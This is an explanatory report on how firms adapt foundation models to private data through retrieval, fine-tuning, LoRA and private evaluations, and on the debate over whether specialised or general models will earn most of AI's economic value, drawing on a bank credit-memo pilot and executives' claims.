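# Specialised AI models trained on private data: their share of AI's economic value, and what would count as AGI

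## How a foundation model is fitted to one firm

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on general models, which are foundation models that their makers sell for any use. These models are trained on a great deal of public text, but usually not on a particular company's loan files or internal manuals. Firms can supply that material in several ways, which differ considerably in cost and in what they achieve.

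The choice matters because people disagree about where the money in AI will come from. Some executives and analysts expect most of it to come from models that firms adapt to their private data, which other organisations cannot lawfully or practically obtain. Others expect general models to do the same work better if given the right documents at the right moment. People often call the most advanced form of general model artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though they dispute the definition.

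*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at an unnamed large global bank in which AI helps draft credit memos. In a credit memo, an analyst argues whether the bank should lend to a company, covering the borrower's business, its accounts and how it would repay. Analysts upload company filings, broker research and the bank's own "spreads" (the borrower's accounts, re-entered in a standard layout). The software drafts one of 13 sections, with citations. The analyst edits the draft, and a further step checks it against the bank's credit policy.

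### Private data in the input

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. The cheapest way to fit a model to the bank is to leave the weights alone and put the private material in the input. The bank can write its house rules for headings, tone and citations into the prompt, and perhaps add two good old memos to imitate. This takes someone who knows the job and can write clear instructions, but no machine-learning staff. It stops working when the relevant material no longer fits in the input.

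Retrieval is used when the bank's documents don't all fit in the prompt. Software cuts them into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks for the repayment section, the software converts the request in the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar lists and pastes the best few into the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up. It retrieved the 20 nearest chunks of 1,000 tokens each, then used a second model to re-rank them and kept four.

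Retrieval suits facts that change and facts that someone must be able to trace. When the borrower files new accounts, the bank adds them to the index and the next draft can use them. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge stored in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its source. *IndustryLLM* (2026), on models for industrial purchasing, also favours leaving volatile facts to retrieval. In a credit memo, traceability matters as much as accuracy. Ali and colleagues score a sentence as a hallucination if the permitted sources do not support it, even if it is true.

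Access rights are another reason to keep records outside the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. An index can enforce those permissions file by file, but there is no comparable way to restrict access to records trained into a model's weights.

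According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for firms whose questions concern documents the model's maker never trained on. The analyst firm Forrester also treats memo drafting as a retrieval job in *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending*. The search is the weak point, because if it returns the wrong passage, the model will quote that passage faithfully. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that splitting documents into chunks breaks evidence apart, and that the top few hits may not cover everything relevant. For example, the search might return a loan condition on page 12 but miss its exception on page 50.

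Retrieval may also help a model less with how a firm works and writes than with facts. Computer Weekly's *Fine-tuning to deliver business AI value* quotes Ranveer Chandra of Microsoft, who argued that ready-made models with retrieval can miss a firm's processes, terminology and style. Chandra was promoting a Microsoft tuning product at the time, but the distinction is fair, and it is the usual reason for changing a model's weights.

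### Private data in the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the bank collects pairs, each consisting of the filings an analyst worked from and the memo section a senior colleague approved. For each pair, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the approved text, then adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. After enough pairs, the model writes in the house style without being instructed to. The method needs clean examples of finished work and the inputs behind them. It is good for format, tone and recurring judgements.

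How well a model learns new facts depends heavily on how the training presents them. Yang and colleagues wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024 and tested three small open models whose training had ended earlier. Unaided, the models got 28–33% right, barely better than guessing. Scores rose to 32–39% with further training on the raw articles, 65–75% with retrieval, and 81–88% with supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. The last result overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the tuned models had practised on questions that another AI wrote from the same articles, and a bank rarely knows next month's questions. The models were also old and small by 2026 standards.

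Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts, but not an approved answer. In a common version, the model writes several drafts of the same section, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make drafts like those that beat the group's average more likely. The grader can test computer code by running it, but to score a credit memo it needs a rubric, a list of criteria that a good memo meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a medical test, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating.

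Grading with a judge model can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 320 prompts, each with roughly seven criteria written by experts. The judge model's fees came to about $12, which excludes the cost of the experts' work. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined with further training.

Any change to a model's weights can damage what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but the supervised models lost much more of their older ability. The reason seems to be that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to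 settle on a solution close to where the model began. The paper measured the change in behaviour with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and found that it predicted forgetting fairly well under both methods. In a toy image task, supervised training on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

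With a very large archive, a firm can go further and continue the model's original training, which consists of predicting raw text token by token. Kini, Chandra and colleagues did this at Google with about a trillion tokens of internal code, code reviews, bug fixes and documentation, as described in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). In a blind trial with 29,000 developers over seven working days in September 2025, the resulting model, Gemini for Google, needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than ordinary Gemini, and the code that developers accepted from it survived into final submissions about 17% more often.

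In their first attempt, they started from the finished Gemini, and its general skills collapsed. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of Gemini's original training data back in and by starting from an earlier, unfinished version of the model.

| Test of general skill (% correct) | Ordinary Gemini | Continued from the finished model | Earlier branch, original data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
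| Data science | 45.8 | 11.9 | 39.0 |
| Code from plain-language requests | 74.6 | 36.3 | 70.3 |
| Competitive programming | 16.6 | 1.3 | 12.0 |

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews earlier research that fits this pattern: continued training helps in the chosen field but can hurt elsewhere, and replaying general data limits the harm. It is less clear how much of this applies to a bank. Kini and colleagues did not compare training directly with retrieval, so a bank cannot learn from their trial whether to train on its records or index them. Google had access to an unfinished version of Gemini because it owns the model, while a customer renting it would not. A trillion tokens is also 500 times the two billion that a bank would have in 100,000 old memos of 20,000 tokens each.

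### Low-rank adaptation and open weights

Most firms that fine-tune have far less data than Google, and they can train far fewer numbers. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

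W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling number. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so they hold 262,144 numbers each and 524,288 together, one thirty-second as many as W. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096, so it can be added to W, but it can change the matrix's output in at most 64 independent directions. The method assumes that learning the bank's way of writing memos takes no more than that. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

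The trained pair, called an adapter, is small enough to swap in and out. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each custom version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapters together took up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would have taken up 35 terabytes. A bank could keep one base model with an adapter for credit memos and another for customer complaints.

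How well LoRA works depends on how much there is to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared it with full fine-tuning across many ranks and datasets. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It used slightly more than two-thirds as much computing per training pass. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold, which is why Kini and colleagues rejected it for their trillion tokens. It also did worse when applied only to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Yang and colleagues had used LoRA this way, so their poor result for training on raw articles may understate what such training can do. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that the two methods leave the weights with very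 different internal structure, even when the resulting models score equally well.

A firm can't access the weights of a closed model, so it depends on the maker to offer tuning as a service, and the maker can withdraw that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and active customers lose the ability to start new tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. With an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the weights, a firm can download a copy, train it and run it on its own machines. Forrester reports that most of the custom models firms now release, several of them for law, tax or insurance, are open-weight models with further training.

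In their 2025 interviews, Pan and colleagues found that 14 of 20 teams did not change the model's weights and 17 of 20 used closed models. Teams said that tuning takes a lot of work and doesn't carry over to a new version of the base model, so they would have to pay for the training again.

### Private data as a test

A bank can also use its private data to judge models. A private evaluation is a firm's own test of good work, made up of real tasks, the answers an expert would give, and rules for scoring. The bank can use it to choose a model and decide whether to trust that model with the job, without changing the model itself.

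In the credit-memo pilot, the bank set two thresholds for each measure before anyone saw results. A model that missed the looser threshold failed, one that met the stricter threshold could go into wider use, and anything in between needed extra review. For hallucinated sentences, the thresholds were 10% and 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 1.6% and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 scored 3.2%. Gemini's citations were also more precise, at 88% against 76%. But the step that checks drafts against credit policy caught 95% of the required items with Llama and only 80% with Gemini. When Ali and colleagues weighted all the measures equally, Llama scored higher on their index, 2.59 to 2.45. When they gave more weight to hallucinations and citations, Gemini scored higher, 2.62 to 2.37. The choice between them depends on which mistakes matter most to this bank, so a public ranking cannot settle it.

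The scores are only illustrative, because the pilot kept no record of sample sizes and may not have run the two models under identical conditions. By the paper's formula, distinguishing thresholds five points apart at a score near 85% takes about 196 graded items per measure (1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05²). This route mainly needs expert time, which may explain why only five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built a test set.

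A firm can write a rubric to choose a model and later use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the same private judgement shapes the model's weights. The firm can also reuse the rubric and its test set on later models, whereas an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

### What "own model" and "economic value" can mean

When a bank refers to its own model, it may mean a language model adapted to its work by one of these routes, or a model trained from the start on transaction records, which learns payment patterns and can help predict fraud or default. The two use different data and do different jobs. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that a generative system can read the borrower's documents and draft the memo without being the model that scores the credit.

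"Main economic value" is just as vague, because it could mean value created, the total benefit an activity produces, or value captured, the part that a given party keeps as profit. To calculate the bank's net benefit, Ali and colleagues add up the analysts' time saved, better decisions and avoided losses. They then subtract the costs of running the system, fitting it into the bank's software, reviewing drafts and redoing bad ones, along with the expected damage from errors that reviewers miss. If 1.6% of sentences lack support and reviewers catch 70% of those, about one sentence in 200 is still unsupported when it reaches a lending decision.

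A firm may not keep all the benefit its AI tool creates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the memo tool is worth $10 million a year to the bank before it pays for the AI. The bank pays the model's supplier $2 million, of which the supplier spends $1.5 million on computing and keeps $0.5 million. If rival banks buy equally good tools, competition might force the bank to pass $6 million to borrowers through cheaper loans, leaving it with $2 million. If the bank's private data made its tool better than anything rivals could buy, it might keep much of that $6 million as well. A forecast that private data will account for most of AI's value could therefore be wrong about profit even if it is right about benefit.

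## The case that models trained on private data will earn the most

Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the database company Oracle, told investors in December 2025 that training AI on public data was the largest and fastest-growing business in history. He expected models that reason on private data to become "an even larger and more valuable business", as Evans (2026), in *Larry Ellison’s 2026 Target*, reports. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and theCUBE Research, the analyst arm of the publisher SiliconANGLE, have argued along similar lines. None of them sets the argument out step by step, but their statements add up to something like this:

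1. General models learn from much the same public data by much the same methods, so they become interchangeable and competition pushes their prices down.
2. What sets a firm apart from its rivals is knowledge that isn't public.
3. A firm can put that knowledge into AI, which then does the firm's work better than a general model could without it.
4. Whoever controls the result keeps the gain.

On this view, most of the money goes to the firms that hold private data, and the makers of general models end up selling a cheap commodity.

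These four premises don't show that models trained on private data will earn the most, because all four could be true even if private knowledge mattered to only a small part of the work that firms pay AI to do. People who hold this view also forecast different things. Ellison forecasts the size of a market, and he would be right even if banks simply paid OpenAI to have ChatGPT read their loan files. theCUBE Research forecasts who will profit, and says private enterprises will capture the majority of the value. Nadella is less confident than either. He thinks a few general models could absorb everyone's expertise and take most of the returns, and he is telling firms how to prevent that.

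### Interchangeable models

theCUBE Research argued for the first premise in November 2024, in SiliconANGLE’s *Why Jamie Dimon is Sam Altman’s biggest competitor* (2024). Dimon runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Altman runs OpenAI. The leading models share a basic design, and their makers train them on the same kind of computing hardware, so the analysts concluded that only data could set them apart. They cited an estimate that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year, while the price of using a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen about ten-thousandfold in three years. Dimon could stay out of that race and buy its products cheaply.

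SiliconANGLE's follow-up, *How Jamie Dimon becomes Sam Altman's biggest competitor* (2025), added that rivals were catching up with each new leading model within weeks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nadella said that the price of a token halves about every three months, according to dig.watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). At that rate, the price falls to about a sixteenth of its starting level in a year.

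But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, and a maker can charge more for its newest model. Revenue can also rise while prices fall, if use grows fast enough. theCUBE Research conceded in 2025 that makers can recover their training costs as long as the market keeps pace with them.

The analysts also expected general models to run short of fresh public text, perhaps by 2027 or 2028. That is now a weak reason to expect a slowdown. In mid-2026, Fast Company's *Satya Nadella is asking the right AI question* described the leading models as still improving at remarkable speed. It concluded that intelligence was becoming abundant, so the advantage would move to whoever organises it well. This is a stronger premise because it holds even if general models keep improving, as long as they improve at a similar pace.

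It is less clear how easily a customer can swap one model for another. In June 2026 Nadella said that all of Microsoft's AI products let customers choose among models from several makers. His interviewer had heard that switching was harder than it looked, and suspected that a model and the software around it increasingly work as one package. According to an editor's note in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's models for Copilot Cowork, one of those products.

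### Knowledge that isn't public

JPMorgan holds about 150 petabytes of data, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on less than one. theCUBE Research took this comparison from Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. By 2025, theCUBE's analysts had heard that the bank might hold closer to 1,000 petabytes. They warned both times that volume alone proves little. For example, the 100,000 old credit memos imagined earlier, at two billion tokens, would take up about eight gigabytes, or one part in 19 million of 150 petabytes, yet they may well hold more of the bank's judgement than the rest of the archive.

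The more persuasive version of the second premise concerns tacit knowledge, which people use at work but seldom write down. A credit analyst might know which borrowers' forecasts to distrust, though no manual lists them. theCUBE Research connects this to the history of business software. Firms bought standard packages for work that everyone does the same way, such as payroll, and paid for custom programs in some other areas. They left many unusual processes to people, because programmers would have had to write out every rule and exception by hand.

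AI agents could learn those exceptions on the job. The 2024 article describes a demonstration of a Microsoft agent that prepares for new employees. The agent offered a choice of laptops to an employee who worked in events and needed a tablet. A person stepped in, and the system learned to offer tablets to later event planners. This exception is minor, but a bank has thousands of more important ones. AI developers call records of how someone got from a problem to a solution "reasoning traces", and theCUBE Research expects them to be worth more for training than finished documents alone.

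If tacit knowledge is what counts, most of what a firm needs is not in the 150 petabytes. The firm first has to collect it by recording how its staff handle difficult cases and what they correct, so a large old bank has no automatic lead over a smaller one that starts recording sooner.

General-model makers can also buy some of this expertise by paying credit analysts to explain how they think. The 2024 article dismissed this idea, arguing that firms would never give up such valuable knowledge for modest pay. A year later, the same writers reported that Meta had paid about $15 billion for half of Scale AI, largely for its network of experts. They also thought OpenAI might soon use models to write expert questions and grade the answers. The knowledge that any good credit analyst has may therefore not stay scarce for long. The second premise is more likely to hold for knowledge that only one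 bank has, such as its history with a particular borrower.

### Where the knowledge goes

People who hold this view disagree most about the third premise. Ellison mainly means retrieval. TechFinitive's *Oracle's Larry Ellison outlines AI future built on secure access* describes a system he presented at a 2025 conference that uses retrieval to let any major model reason over a company's records. Oracle uses retrieval on its own customer data to predict what customers will buy and to write personalised sales emails. On the December call, he listed ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Llama as models that could do the reasoning.

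Ellison's argument is doubtful evidence for the claim that models *trained* on private data will earn the most. In his version, a general model does the reasoning and the private records stay in a database. People who expect general models to earn more could agree with nearly all of it.

Nadella argued at Davos that a firm has no sovereignty unless it can embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls. Otherwise, he said, it leaks value to a model company. He called the location of the data centre the least important part of sovereignty. Heise's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* noted that Microsoft's own policy on digital sovereignty still relied on measures such as data borders and European data centres.

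Nadella developed the idea in an essay of June 14, 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints most of it. He wrote that every company will need both human capital, meaning the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people, and "token capital", meaning the AI capability that it builds and owns. He told Stratechery that token capital means having "some set of weights" rather than calling someone else's model. The essay's definition also includes private evaluations, a searchable store of company knowledge, and private reinforcement learning environments, where models practise on records of the firm's real work.

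Together these make what Nadella calls a learning loop. In the credit-memo case, an analyst would correct a draft, and the bank would save both the correction and the steps that led to the mistake. The bank would add the mistake to its private test, train a model on the saved cases, and keep the new version if it scored better on the test. Analysts would then use it and find subtler mistakes, and the bank would make the test harder. Nadella expects the gains to compound, and thinks firms that start early will be hard to catch whatever new general models appear. He gives no example of a firm that has kept such a lead through several generations of general models.

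Others would change the weights in different ways. Mistral, a French AI company, offers full training on a company's own data. theCUBE Research favours training open-weight models by reinforcement learning inside a "digital twin", a live software model of the firm's people, things and processes. Its analysts point to AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top ranks of the strategy game StarCraft II partly by trial and error. Feedback in business can be much slower than in a game, since a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. The analysts acknowledge that the method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and that it doesn't yet carry over to fields like financial forecasting. They hope a good enough twin would supply the missing feedback.

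Nadella also admitted to Stratechery that fine-tuning "kind of didn't work" when Microsoft first promoted it, because companies lacked the tools and a system for collecting the data. He thinks they now have both. His main example was Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, where he said a model with 5 billion weights had produced the same outcome as one with 500 billion. The smaller model could save a lot of money because it is much cheaper to run, but he gave no scores or costs. Matching a large general model also falls short of the third premise, which requires beating it if the gain is to come from better work and not just lower bills.

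### The swap test

Nadella proposes a test of whether a firm controls its AI. The firm should be able to replace its general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built around that model.

This is in tension with Nadella's emphasis on weights. An adapter is tied to its base model, so a bank that kept its expertise only in an adapter would fail the test. Nadella also confirmed to Stratechery that Microsoft offers its deepest customisation only with its own MAI models. He said customers can tune an open-weight model elsewhere and bring it into Microsoft's Copilot. But a bank that chose the deepest customisation would tie that part of its token capital to Microsoft.

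The bank keeps its documents, saved corrections and private test after a swap, and can use them to choose and train a new model. Nadella made a similar point when he told Stratechery that private evaluations may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. A bank could also pass by running its own small model alongside a general one and replacing only the general one. Either way, the lasting asset is the means of making a specialist model, and the weights are closer to a product that the firm has to remake from time to time.

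He had hinted at this in January. When his host at Davos asked whether one model would dominate, he said firms would use many, and that a firm's intellectual property lay in how it combined them with its own data. That answer is much closer to Ellison's position than what he himself had said about weights a minute earlier.

### Paying twice

The fourth premise is about who keeps the gain. In another essay in July 2026, Nadella wrote that firms using someone else's model pay for intelligence twice, once in money and again in the knowledge they must reveal to make the model useful. He was reversing a puzzle from the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Raj (2026) summarises in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*. In Arrow's puzzle, a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. In Nadella's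 version, the buyer reveals information in order to use the AI.

Suppose the model drafts a memo that counts a one-off property sale as regular income, and the analyst fixes it. The bank gets a better memo, and anyone who keeps the correction gets an example of how to analyse credit. According to Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, Nadella calls such corrections "exhaust", along with prompts and the tools that agents use. If the supplier trained on this material, the bank's rivals could pay to use the improved model. Suppliers have offered guarantees about customers' data, so how much knowledge leaks depends partly on the contract.

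Nadella's remedy is what he calls a trust boundary around the firm's data, traces, tests, adapted weights and memory. He also expects firms to demand the right to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs of general ones. Sullivan, in *Satya Nadella makes the case for AI independence*, calls this Nadella's most provocative argument, because OpenAI and other suppliers forbid distillation. Nadella finds the ban ironic because these companies trained on other people's writing without asking. Microsoft is better placed than its customers to distil. Nadella told Stratechery that it has rights to OpenAI's technology, and that some of its own models' gains come from a form of distillation.

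Even if the boundary holds, the supplier still sets a price, and the fourth premise depends on that price staying low. Nadella doubts that suppliers can charge for results, because customers who profit from a tool don't want to share the proceeds. Suppliers would then have to charge for use, and competition would keep that price down, but only if several models are good enough for the job. If just one could write an acceptable credit memo, its maker could charge a great deal without ever seeing the bank's records. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first, and a lasting lead for one general model would weaken both. Rival banks with similar tools could also compete the gain away, as in the earlier example of cheaper loans.

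Nadella also makes a political argument. He wrote in June that society would not tolerate all the returns going to a few models, and he compared the danger to the way outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies. He may be right about the backlash. A backlash would give governments a reason to step in, but it isn't evidence about where profits will go if they don't.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On June 12, 2026, two days before Nadella's June essay, many firms got a practical reason to worry about relying on one supplier. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic believed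 that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had launched three days earlier and that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

The cut-off lasted less than three weeks. By June 27 the government had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders but was still blocking Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions, according to a June 30 report (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

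The Stack reasonably connected the episode with Nadella's swap test. A bank that used Fable 5 through prompts and retrieval could have switched to another model quickly, perhaps with worse results, while one running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have had to switch. A firm that had trained its expertise into a closed model and then lost access to it would be in the worst position. The episode was more a warning than a test, because few firms can have depended heavily on models that were three days old.

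It also shows the risk of relying on one supplier. A firm can protect itself by adding a second supplier or using an unmodified open-weight model, and neither involves private data. Nolan reported in July that the block had led companies to consider using more than one supplier. She also reported that open models made up 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by Vercel, a web infrastructure company. Amazon's chief technology officer, she reported, had seen customers move to open models, which he attributed to cost and transparency. None of this shows that these firms were training the models on their own records, or that doing so made them more money.

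### What the holders sell

Each executive recommends a way of using private data that suits a product their company sells. Oracle sells databases and a platform that connects them to other companies' models, so retrieval suits it. Microsoft rents out the cloud computing in which firms would build their learning loops, licenses the MAI models, and sells Agent 365, a tool for managing agents from any supplier. Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) describes Agent 365 as a "control plane". Mistral sells the training it recommends. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, also accuses the AI labs of extracting their customers' know-how, and Palantir promises that its Foundry platform lets firms use any model without exposing their own know-how. theCUBE Research discloses that many of the companies it writes about are sponsors or clients.

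Oracle and Microsoft also have a financial interest in general models. Oracle earns money from training them, and at the 2025 conference Ellison showed off a Texas campus with more than 450,000 Nvidia chips for that purpose. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest financial backer and has invested in Anthropic, so part of its wealth depends on general models doing well. The companies that make general models have just as strong a motive to argue the opposite case.

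In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha wrote that Nadella's June essay suited Microsoft perfectly and was probably right anyway. Both can be true, because who profits from the answer doesn't affect whether models are interchangeable or whether a tuned model writes better credit memos, and outsiders can measure both. A seller's interest matters more when others can't check what he says. Ellison says that Oracle's databases hold most of the world's high-value private data and that all its database and application customers want models to reason over it. Karp says that business customers are privately "livid" with their AI suppliers. Nadella says that the tools missing from the first round of fine-tuning now exist. Of these claims, Nadella's matters most to the third premise, and published experiments can test it.

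## The case that general models will earn the most

People who expect general models to earn the most can accept that private data is valuable, but they doubt that a firm has to train its own model to use it. If a bank can give its loan files to the newest general model and get a memo as good as a specialist would write, it has little reason to pay for training and will pay the general model's supplier instead. They can point to the history of AI research, to experiments that compare letting a model read data with training it on that data, to how fast models go out of date, and to how varied most well-paid work is.

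### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which use more computing power are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. If that were true, they could improve a system only by building in what human experts know. This approach helps at first, but progress then levels off, and researchers who use far more computing overtake those who rely on it. Many chess researchers had spent years encoding how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

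OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a modern example. OpenAI made a specialist version of its general model o1, called o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Engineers gave o1-ioi extra reinforcement learning on programming and designed a procedure for choosing which of its programs to submit. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran them on test inputs, grouped those whose outputs matched, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 out of 600, around the middle of the field.

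OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model trained with more reinforcement learning. With the same limit of 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had learned to write a slow but simple solution and use it to check its faster one, which replaced part of what the engineers had built by hand.

On the contest site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1,673, the specialised o1-ioi reached 2,214, and o3, a later general model, reached 2,724. Specialising was the right choice for anyone who needed the best model for programming contests at the time, but the specialist's lead lasted only until o3.

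Sutton's lesson counts only partly against models trained on private data. He warns against writing human knowledge into a system by hand, and he names learning as one of the two methods that scale. Training a model on a bank's corrected memos is learning, while a long prompt full of house rules is closer to what he warns against, even when it is given to a general model. His argument about scale does threaten specialised models, because a leading AI company can increase its computing and data much faster than one bank can.

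Developers of specialised models can also switch to a better base model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The method was to generate many programs, group them by behaviour and rank them, much as OpenAI's engineers had done for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full training pipeline that also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Its developers then adapted it to produce a model for the 2026 contest. Programming contests are an easy case, though, because software can grade every attempt, whereas credit memos have to be graded against a rubric.

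### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The best-known attempt to build a specialist model from scratch came from the financial data company Bloomberg in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights, trained for 53 days on 512 Nvidia chips. The training used about 80% of a dataset containing 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. According to *FinGPT* (2023), the model cost about $2.67 million, and such models date quickly because markets keep changing.

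Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up only 0.7% of the training text. Web pages that Bloomberg had selected for their financial content made up 42%, and publicly available company filings made up 2%. The project was therefore more a test of whether a large, carefully chosen collection of financial text makes a better model than of whether one firm's private data does.

BloombergGPT outperformed open models of its day on finance tasks. It averaged 62.5 on five public tasks, while the next best model, which had more than three times as many weights, averaged 54.4. The gap was much wider on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, in which a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on those tests, and the next best model averaged 35.8.

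Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues, several of whom worked at J.P. Morgan, ran OpenAI's general models on the same five public tasks (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, 2023). For each task, the last column gives the best result they list for a small model trained on that task alone.

| Task (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
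|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests and lost only on finding names. It scored 33 points higher on questions about earnings reports, which require arithmetic over tables.

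The comparison in the table is rougher than it looks. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, since Bloomberg had not released the model. Their news headline data had six labels, while Bloomberg's had nine. They also didn't test GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tasks, where BloombergGPT had its largest lead over other models. They suspected that GPT-4 won because it was bigger. If so, the financial text may have helped BloombergGPT, but not enough to make up for its smaller size. A model of GPT-4's size with the same financial training might have done better than either.

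The small models complicate both sides' arguments, because they beat GPT-4 by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names, but each could do only one job. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports a similar result in medicine, where models with 345 million weights, trained on hospital notes, beat much larger general models that worked from prompts. So in 2023 a broad specialist lost to a better general model, while narrow specialists often did at least as well as general models. General models have improved a great deal since then.

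### Private data without private weights

Bloomberg had to train BloombergGPT on financial text in advance. A bank can instead include private text in the prompt when it asks a general model a question, and there is good evidence that models often use text better this way than after training on it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, either by fine-tuning the model on them or by placing them all in its input. One set described fictional celebrities, such as the director of a film that doesn't exist. When the training text always put the name before the description, the fine-tuned model could almost never pick the right name from the description. The model was right nearly every time when it was given the same sentences in its input instead of being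 fine-tuned on them.

A bank could run into this problem if its memos always named the borrower before the guarantor. A model trained on them might correctly say who guarantees company A's loan but fail to say whose loans company B guarantees, which the bank would need to know if B got into financial trouble.

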